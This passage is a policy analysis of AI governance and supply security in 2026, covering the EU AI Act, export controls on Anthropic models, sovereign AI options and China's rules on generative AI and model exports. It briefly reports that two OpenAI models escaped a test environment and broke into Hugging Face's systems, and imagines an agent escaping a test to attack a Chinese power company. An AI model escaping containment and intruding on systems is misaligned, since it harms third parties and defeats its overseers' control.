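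An incident in July showed how much the office depends on what companies tell it. Two OpenAI models got out of a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company's blog, according to the Chinese business news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

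Large fines under the AI Act could also provoke political retaliation. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". The American government can respond to a fine on an American developer with tariffs or by delaying European access to the next model.

### Whether other countries have followed the EU

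Schwab and colleagues provide the best evidence on whether the AI Act has had a Brussels effect on foreign lawmakers. They studied the EU and 19 countries that have no frontier developer, including Britain, Canada, France, India, Japan, Kenya and Brazil.

From 8 June to 30 July 2026, five researchers reviewed laws, official guidance, strategies and bills in their original texts. They found 101 relevant documents and sorted the provisions into four areas: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, banning certain uses or abilities and detecting breaches, and reporting serious incidents. They used AI to help extract the provisions, and recorded a country as having no rule only after a complete search. Outside experts checked the results for every jurisdiction.

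Sixteen of the 20 jurisdictions had provisions in at least three areas, but only 22% of all provisions were in binding law. The contrast was sharpest for evaluation, where six of 136 provisions were binding. Two of those six, one in the EU and one in South Korea, applied to the company that built the model, although the paper's abstract states that no jurisdiction outside the EU has such a duty. In 90 of the 136, the organisation could test itself.

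Eleven jurisdictions had a public body that evaluated AI, but only the EU's AI Office could act on its findings. Outside the EU, no developer was yet under a binding duty to report a serious incident to anyone.

Few countries have copied the AI Act's separate duties for general-purpose models, the European rules that matter most for frontier models. Apart from South Korea, countries that borrowed from the Act mostly took its categories for high-risk uses instead. Chile has a bill based closely on the Act, but academics, companies and civil society groups opposed it at public hearings, and the government that took office in March 2026 has not supported it.

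Schwab and colleagues also give arguments for and against the idea that companies will spread the rules themselves. The argument against is that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and give only its European customers the full documentation, at little extra cost. The argument for is that signatories will follow the Code of Practice worldwide, because it requires safety measures in the model itself and separate versions would be too expensive.

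The second argument is more convincing for tests and safeguards, because a test done for Europe also covers the same model when it is released in Brazil. But this counts as European influence only if the developer would otherwise have skipped the test, and several signatories were already testing their models for dangerous capabilities before the code existed.

The survey covers what the documents require rather than what officials do, and leaves out defence and national security. Schwab and colleagues acknowledge that they based their categories partly on the AI Act, which helps the EU score well. They also used California's threshold and outside estimates of compute to decide which countries had no frontier developer. France, home to Mistral, and Canada, home to Cohere, were both counted as having none. Kaplan's figures cast doubt on that test, since leading models can fall below the threshold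 and outside estimates can be wrong.

### Why market rules did not secure Mythos

The AI Act's duties were already in force when Anthropic began sharing Mythos Preview in April 2026, but the AI Office could not enforce them until August. Earlier enforcement would not have helped much, because the office can make a company change or withdraw a model but cannot make it supply one.

A state can require foreign companies to meet a rule before they sell in its market. This works when a company wants to sell there and its own government allows it. Security of supply means that a foreign seller keeps delivering even when its government would prefer otherwise. To secure supply, a buyer needs a substitute, an enforceable promise or something the seller's government doesn't want to lose. A large market helps a state impose rules on companies but is much less useful for securing supply, because threatening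 to exclude a company has little force when its government has already stopped the sales.

If the EU had ordered Anthropic to keep Fable 5 running for Europeans in June, the company would have had to choose between a European fine and American criminal penalties. It would almost certainly have obeyed the US government, because its staff and computers are in the United States.

The power to examine models is more useful. The AI Office no longer has to wait for an American agency to share its results to learn what a model on the European market can do. But the power does not let European banks or grid operators use the model to find flaws in their own software. ENISA got access to Mythos 5 in September, a month after the new powers began, but its talks with Anthropic had begun in June, and no public evidence connects the access to the powers.

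The loss in June was also smaller than European politicians suggested. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) argued a week after the order that most European businesses could use another model, and that public bodies did not yet rely heavily on American models. Cyber defence was the main exception. Europe's dependence will grow as ministries and utilities adopt these tools, so a similar order in 2028 could do far more damage.

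### National programmes before and after June

Governments have announced large sums for what they call sovereign AI, meaning AI under national control. They announced much of this funding before the June order, so it is weak evidence that the order changed their plans.

The EU's InvestAI programme aims to raise €200 billion and support four or five "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 chips each. Woodward and Rogoyski compare these with Colossus 2, a data centre that Musk's company has in the United States, which already has about 550,000 chips. European industry also pays roughly twice as much for electricity as American industry. AI Frontiers reports that the EU had scaled down its gigafactory plans by June.

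The Commission has also proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act to expand European computing infrastructure, after several delays. Schwab and colleagues found that the proposal defines general-purpose AI but imposes none of the safety duties they looked for, which fits its purpose of increasing supply. The Commission has also promised to fund a European capacity to evaluate models, including their cyber skills, by 2027.

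France has its own developer, Mistral. After the order, the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. France has no binding national law on general-purpose AI and relies on the EU's. Its own contribution is guidance, strategy and support for European independence, an idea that politicians from rival parties share.

Britain has spent more on public computing. In June 2026 it published a £1.1 billion hardware plan, including £750 million for a national supercomputer due in 2030. Two months earlier it had launched a £500 million investment programme for British AI companies. A group of British firms is also training an open-weight national model on Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol, with release planned for late 2026. Such a model would have kept working through the June order, though it would have been less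 capable than Fable 5.

Canada promised in its 2026 strategy to expand its AI safety institute, and its National Research Council has advertised for staff to evaluate frontier models. A Canadian expert told Schwab and colleagues that the country's voluntary code has little effect because the major frontier developers have not signed it. Cohere's merger with the German company Aleph Alpha may do more for the supply of AI. AI Frontiers cites the merger as an example of how middle powers could invest in each other's industries.

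Japan uses its position as a customer. Under a 2026 guideline, ministries that buy generative AI must have it checked before use and again after a major update. The guideline applies only to government suppliers and has no legal force, but a Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies read ministry guidance as an instruction to "obey". Japan has also paid for some domestic models and computing capacity as a fallback. Japan and the United Arab Emirates together account for over two-thirds of the sovereign AI investment that governments have disclosed, according to an index by the think tank CNAS.

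India has concentrated on using AI. Its government supports models such as Sarvam, trained on Indian languages for work in health and education. In 2026 India also got a supercomputer that runs on American chips and was financed by the United Arab Emirates. The arrangement spreads the cost but leaves India dependent on both the Emirates and the United States.

### Options for dependent states

Woodward and Rogoyski think no country outside the United States and China can realistically keep up with the frontier. They cite estimates that the cost of a leading training run has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020 and could pass $1 billion by 2027.

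Kaplan's statement weakens this part of their case, because runs that took less compute than outsiders thought probably also cost less. Isambard-AI has 5,448 chips, each about as fast as an H100. At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, they could perform 10^25 operations in 54 days and 10^26 in nearly 18 months. One of the EU's planned gigafactories, using chips of the same speed, could do the larger run in about a month.

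The final training run is only part of the expense of building a leading model. Developers also pay for failed experiments, scarce researchers and the chips needed to serve customers. If Anthropic can build leading models with less compute than expected, its knowledge of how to do so is worth more, and a government cannot simply buy it. Most states therefore still seem unable to keep up, although the cost of chips may be a smaller part of the reason.

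Woodward and Rogoyski recommend a mixture of cheaper measures. The table gives their rough costs where they estimate them:

| Option | Cost | Remaining dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed access | Political concessions, such as limits on work with China | The supplier's government, which has to keep its word |
| Models on national hardware | Tens of millions to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Imported chips |
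| Open-weight models | Free to download; under $10 million to adapt one | Foreign developers, for each new generation |
| Pooled regional capacity | $3–5 billion for a cluster of 100,000 chips | Imported chips and the agreement of partner states |
| Talent and testing | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Access to the models, and staff who may emigrate |
| Basic security | No overall estimate; can start small | Software makers, for patches |

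*Guaranteed access* would be an agreement between governments, with published criteria for any restriction, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and some remedy if the supplier breaks the deal. It is the only option that would provide the best models, but other governments might not believe the promise. The United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000 but kept the ability to deny it in a crisis, and Europe paid for its own satellite system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the United States.

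An agreement would be more credible if the United States also had something to lose. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that dependent states negotiate using their own strengths, such as ASML's chipmaking machines. AI Frontiers proposes that Europe build data centres for American developers, which are short of computing power. In May Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month to rent capacity from Musk's company, a direct competitor. A country that hosted these data centres could disrupt them, but the June order applied to Anthropic's models wherever they ran, so hosting alone would not have kept Fable 5 available.

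*Running models on national hardware* protects a ministry from a sudden cut-off and keeps its prompts out of foreign hands. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for running its Kimi K3 model. The model's 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights, fill 2.8 terabytes at one byte each, and an H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone need 20 chips. At the $30,000 to $50,000 per chip implied by Woodward and Rogoyski's figures for large clusters, 64 chips would cost about $2 million to $3 million. $100 million would therefore buy roughly 30 to 50 of these 64-chip groups, enough for sensitive government work but not for a whole economy.

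The CNAS index found that about 70% of sovereign AI projects involve a foreign partner, and that four-fifths of those partners are American. A national data centre may therefore only shift a country's dependence from American cloud services to American chips. That is still an improvement in an emergency, because chips keep working after the supplier stops selling them.

*Open-weight models* can run on that hardware, and no government can switch off a copy that a ministry already has. By December 2026, the best of them matched June's leading closed model in British cyber tests. But attackers can download the same models and remove their safeguards. The next generation might also never be released, since Beijing could stop its companies from publishing weights. In July, the United States considered restricting access to Chinese open models.

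American companies disagreed about that idea. An association of 179 technology founders and companies asked Washington to keep foreign open models available and to base any restrictions on a model's capabilities and use. Two days later, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others argued in a statement that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. OpenAI and Anthropic did not sign the second statement when it was first published, and Axios reported that they had lobbied officials about Chinese open models that week. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to keep their own copies of the weights instead of relying on a website or cloud service that could lose permission to offer them.

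They also recommend that important organisations use at least two suppliers, preferably from different producing countries, and regularly practise switching to an open-weight model. In practice the second producing country is China, so a government that has banned DeepSeek from its offices may struggle to follow this advice. Using two American suppliers would protect that government if one company failed, but not if an order covered both.

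*Pooling capacity* lets small states share a computing centre that none could afford alone. Its main weakness is delay, because the partners have to agree on sites, money and who gets to use the chips. The EU's shrinking gigafactory plans show the problem. AI Frontiers suggests copying the Eurofighter programme, in which several European governments bought a combat aircraft together. That could work for data centres, but a cluster planned over several years may open with outdated chips.

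*Talent* matters for every other option, since somebody has to test, adapt and run the models. The usual objection is that trained people leave for countries with better pay and more computing power, a worry Woodward and Rogoyski share. But they also cite Stanford AI Index figures showing that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017. If those figures are right, other countries have a better chance of keeping their specialists than they did a decade ago.

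Basic security is the cheapest place to start. Woodward and Rogoyski judge that a government short of money would almost certainly get more protection from patching systems and controlling passwords than from training a model. They also include containing AI agents, because the July break-in at Hugging Face followed from OpenAI's decision to run models with reduced safeguards in an environment that was not properly isolated. A hospital does not need to own a frontier model to limit what its AI agents can access.

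The objection is that basic security practices may not be enough as attackers' models improve. Mythos Preview found flaws that experts had missed for decades and that better password policies would not have fixed. Against attackers who can find such flaws, defenders would need either a comparable model or a patch from someone who has one.

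## China: control of models at home, open models and new institutions abroad

Several fallback plans available to dependent states rely on Chinese open-weight models, and therefore on Beijing letting its companies publish them. Since 2023, Chinese regulators have controlled what chatbots may tell the public at home. In 2026 they proposed adding large models and AI agents to China's existing controls on technology exports, even as Xi Jinping promised to share AI with the developing world.

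### What a developer must do before a public launch

China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services for the public in mainland China. They exempt models that a company uses only internally or offers only abroad. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes almost any public chatbot, the company must assess its security and file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. A 2024 document from the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260-003, sets out what the company has to do:

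1. *Training data.* People inspect a random sample of at least 4,000 items, and at least 96% must be acceptable.
2. *Question bank.* The company writes at least 2,000 test questions that cover 31 listed risks.
3. *Answers.* It puts at least 1,000 of the questions to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
4. *Refusals.* The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions, and no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones.

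The permitted questions include some on China's political system and history, so a developer cannot pass by making the model refuse all political questions. The developer then sends its results to the regulator's provincial office, which can test the model itself before the national regulator decides. Companies that build an app on another company's filed model complete a simpler registration. A national standard that builds on the 2024 document took effect in November 2025.

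Most of the 31 risks concern political content, discrimination, commercial misconduct and individual rights. The document also tells developers to watch for models that could help someone write malicious software or make biological or chemical weapons, but none of its numerical tests measures that kind of help. A 90% pass mark would be a poor standard for such a test, because a model could give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass, and one working set of instructions for a pathogen could do more harm than the other 99 unacceptable answers combined.

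### New controls on what leaves the country

Some of the Chinese measures that made headlines in 2026 are in force, one is a draft, and others are known only from unnamed sources:

| Measure | When | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Order that Meta undo its purchase of the AI company Manus | April | Manus announced the end of the deal in August |
| Tighter rules on overseas investment | Issued in June | In force since July |
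| Registration before certain transfers of AI technology abroad | 16 October | In force until the new export catalogue replaces it |
| Export catalogue with 23 more AI technologies | 16 October | Draft; consultation closed on 15 November |
| Limits on foreign access to the strongest models | July | Press reports of private meetings |
| Treating leaks of AI technology as a national security offence | July | Press report from one unnamed source |

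Manus, an AI agent company, developed its technology in China, moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025, and agreed in December to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. Chinese ministries opened an investigation within two weeks, as Rong (2026) recounts in the Chinese magazine article *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*. Meta gave up the deal after an order from Beijing. The case is good evidence of influence because Meta is American and Manus was based in Singapore. However, the order concerned ownership and gave Beijing no say over who could use Manus's product.

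In early July, The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, described meetings between the commerce ministry and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Two people familiar with the talks said they covered both closed and more open models. A second report later that month, summarised in OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*, said officials had discussed limiting the transfer of training data abroad and foreign downloads of weights, while letting foreigners keep using hosted services. Companies reportedly warned regulators about tighter controls, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*.

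The draft that followed in October was milder than these reports suggested. Announcement No. 48 of the commerce ministry (商务部, 2026) proposes adding to a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. It leaves out technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers. In answers to reporters (2026), the ministry added that companies would get automatic licences to publish AI technology openly in future, so they could export it almost as soon as they reported it.

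Rong gives three criteria for a restricted model, any one of which is enough:

- training that took at least 10^26 operations
- at least 2 trillion parameters
- capabilities among the ten best in the world

Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max both have more than 2 trillion parameters, but Rong expects little effect on their published versions. The same goes for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is smaller but ranks in the top ten. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 is large and closed, so it is not exempt. A foreign bank could still use it over the internet, because the ministry does not count hosted access as an export. Baidu would need a licence to install it on the bank's own servers, the arrangement that the most security-conscious customers tend to prefer.

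The first criterion closely resembles the American control on closed weights in the Diffusion Rule, which also began at 10^26 operations and left out open models. Washington removed that control in November 2026, a month after Beijing proposed its own. The third criterion will stay useful longer than a fixed number of operations because a ranking changes as the leading models improve. But companies will need to know which ranking officials use.

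The list also covers large computing systems. According to Rong, a Chinese company would need a licence to sell a Gulf or Southeast Asian customer the complete design of a data centre with 10,000 or more AI chips. The ministry promises automatic licences to Chinese companies that build and run their own data centres abroad or install restricted models on their own foreign clouds. The rules therefore make it easier for a Chinese company to keep running a system abroad than to hand it over to a foreign customer.

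For now, companies must register before they sell or license the listed technology abroad, or let a foreigner take control of the company that owns it. They must name the recipient, the country, the purpose and the expected price. Yicai's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026) reports that within a week of the announcement, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and gone ahead with open releases and foreign licensing. That claim was meant to reassure, and it comes from an account linked to the state broadcaster. The account told companies to continue their commercial efforts "as usual", according to Stan's *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (2026).

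Even with an automatic licence, every major open release now has to go through an official. Approval is easy today, but the ministry could later make it harder without creating a new procedure. Legal experts suggested how at a roundtable in May, according to the Reuters story. Basic open-source tools would need only a filing, and more advanced ones would need a security review. Developers would be barred from publishing the most sensitive models at all, or allowed to offer them only in China.

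### How China treats dual-use risk

The October draft treats offensive and defensive cyber technology as more separate than they are. It would ban exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and require a licence for AI-assisted discovery of software flaws, but a strong general-purpose model can do both. Officials could block publication of the best Chinese weights altogether by treating such a model as "malicious code generation" technology. If they applied the term only to specialised tools, a company could publish a model with much the same capabilities under an automatic licence.

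Chinese officials have their own reasons to worry about cyberattacks. Two of Reuters' sources said the authorities feared that Washington might use Mythos against Chinese interests. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the security company 360, has called for a Chinese equivalent. Since 2021, China has required companies to report flaws in their own products to the industry ministry within two days of learning of them. Researchers may not pass undisclosed flaws to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. A Chinese version of Project Glasswing would therefore give the state early knowledge of many flaws, some of them in software that foreigners use.

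The second edition of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which the standards committee published in September 2025, covers a broad range of risks, including loss of human control and the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. It also warns that flaws in open-source models can carry over into whatever people build with them. The framework is not binding, and it sets no level of capability at which a company must hold back a model.

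A framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, and Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, comes closer to doing so. Published in July 2025, it uses "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risks. When the laboratory tested leading Chinese and American models, none crossed a red line. None reached even the yellow line for cyberattacks, but the laboratory could not rule out that most had reached it for biology and chemistry. The cyber result is now badly out of date, because by December 2026 Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on British simulations of cyberattacks.

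Chinese companies have promised more on safety than they have shown. In December 2024, seventeen developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed commitments to test their models and be open about safety. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, had already joined an international pledge in Seoul to publish the risk levels at which it would stop. In a 2025 *Nature* paper on R1, DeepSeek described its safety tests and rated the model by itself as moderately safe, about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and safer with a separate system that screens questions and answers. The tests measured how often R1 gave harmful answers, not how much it would help a novice in a laboratory. People who download the weights don't have to install the screening system.

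Anthropic and OpenAI publish much more about dangerous capabilities than Chinese companies do, but the American government keeps its own benchmark secret. A foreign ministry can at least download an open Chinese model and test for itself how dangerous it is.

### Influence from models that anyone can copy

A country can gain influence when its developers give models away, mostly because users then find it easier to upgrade than to switch. If a company in Nairobi adapts Alibaba's Qwen to answer customers in Swahili, its engineers learn how the model behaves, write software around it and collect test questions that suit it. Upgrading to the next Qwen then takes less work than moving to an American model.

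In November 2025 AI Singapore, a government-backed programme, released a version of its Southeast Asian language model built on the Chinese model Qwen. Earlier versions were based on American models. Singapore has close security ties with Washington and is a founding member of the international testing network, so using a Chinese model evidently did not require it to realign politically.

Chinese models appear to be widely adopted. Researchers from MIT and Hugging Face found that they made up about 17% of downloads from Hugging Face in the year to August 2025, slightly ahead of American models at just under 16%. Chinese state media reported in January 2026 that the Qwen family alone had passed 700 million downloads. Use of hosted Chinese services is more uneven. In the same month, Microsoft, which sells competing services, estimated that DeepSeek had a 56% share in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and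 43% in Russia, and that usage in Africa was two to four times as high as in other regions.

These figures measure influence less well than they seem to. One company's automated system can download the same model thousands of times, while a bank that downloads it once may use it to serve millions of customers. Many adapted versions are experiments that nobody uses. Hugging Face also cannot see how a copy is used after it is downloaded. DeepSeek's high shares in Belarus, Cuba and Russia partly reflect the absence of American services, so they are weak evidence of what people would choose if they had both.

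Open models could also create demand for Chinese hardware and cloud services. When DeepSeek released an experimental model in September 2025, software to run it on Huawei's chips was already available. Such software would make it easier for a foreign operator already running DeepSeek to buy from Huawei. For now this gives China little influence abroad, because its factories cannot make enough chips to meet demand at home and the same weights run well on Nvidia chips in an American cloud. The more immediate benefit is to Chinese chipmakers, which get popular models to optimise for.

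Publishing a model gives up the strongest form of control over it. Beijing cannot switch off a copy of Kimi K3 on a server in Jakarta, read the questions its users ask, or stop an American company from selling access to it. Users can also change behavior they don't like. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions that the Chinese version avoided, and published the result. Fewer users will bother to remove subtler biases, particularly in languages they do not test.

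China therefore gains little power to threaten users of its open models, though it has somewhat more influence over them through its ability to withhold the next generation. Even that influence is limited, because the old model keeps working and competitors might publish their own. A Chinese company can, however, end a hosted service at any time, and its government can order it to do so. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) explains that the October proposals would not restrict hosted access. So the government has been most careful about transfers it cannot reverse, while leaving companies free to expand the kind of access it could later use as leverage.

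### The Shanghai organisation and the United Nations

Prime Minister Li Qiang presented China's Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai in July 2025. The plan has 13 points, including shared computing infrastructure, open-source cooperation, common standards and help for developing countries, and names the United Nations as the main channel for global governance. China also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), provisionally headquartered in Shanghai. A year later, Xi Jinping offered to train thousands of AI practitioners from developing countries and to promote Chinese open-source models, as Tan (2026) describes in *China wants the world to use its AI*.

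For a poorer state, this offer is more concrete than most of what Washington has proposed. The G7's idea of "trusted partners" started with rich allies, and Kenya was the only African founding member of the international testing network. A health ministry with a small budget can adapt an open Chinese model for free, and the training would help it use American or French models too. China's earlier diplomacy also had broad support. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote China's resolution on building AI capacity, which had more than 140 co-sponsors, including the United States.

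The commerce ministry's October answers give some support to a more sceptical reading. The ministry said it would provide "more convenience and support" for technology exports that WAICO members need for joint training, technology sharing and rule-making. Members would then get easier access to technology that Beijing restricts for everyone else. This resembles the country groups in the American Diffusion Rule, although China's offer is vaguer and sets no explicit limits for outsiders. A member that wanted to keep this access would have a reason to avoid offending Beijing over standards, surveillance technology or Taiwan.

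Both readings can be right, since states often help others for selfish reasons. The terms of membership will matter more than the motives. A member that can buy chips from Nvidia, use European safety standards and vote against China without losing support has gained access while giving up little political independence. If Chinese suppliers receive most of the contracts and officials in Shanghai write most of the standards, the organisation will look more like an export programme. So far Beijing has promised favourable treatment, but that promise is not evidence that any member has changed its policy to get it.

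China has less control over the UN bodies. In August 2025 the General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and write reports that summarise the evidence without prescribing policy. No more than two may be nationals of the same country. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the members, including two Chinese and two American experts, by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

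The American vote let China appear as the defender of a process that most countries wanted, while giving up almost nothing. But China cannot direct either of the new bodies. It has two of the panel's 40 members, too few to decide what a report concludes, and the dialogue, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027, has no power to bind anyone. The resolution also confines both bodies to the non-military uses of AI. This limit is awkward for a dual-use technology, because the panel can study whether a model makes it easier for a criminal to attack a hospital, but not how an army uses the same model.

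### Talks with Washington

Chinese and American officials first held formal talks on AI risk in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026 the two governments set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for communicating about incidents, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026) links the new talks to a visit by Xi to the United States, after which the two sides also agreed to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods.

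A channel of this kind could be useful even between governments that distrust each other. If an AI agent escaped from a test in California and broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing would at first have no way to tell an accident from an attack. An early message might prevent retaliation if Chinese officials believed it, but they would be hard to convince while each government keeps its strongest evidence about its own models secret.

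The dialogue has not stopped either side from adding controls. Beijing published its draft catalogue within weeks, and Washington restricted chip rentals a month after that. Wendy Cutler, of the Asia Society Policy Institute, warned that the Chinese draft could provoke American countermeasures and said it showed how fragile the trade truce was. China's commerce ministry said the draft did not target any particular country. Rong more candidly describes the control list as a bargaining chip for China in international AI negotiations.
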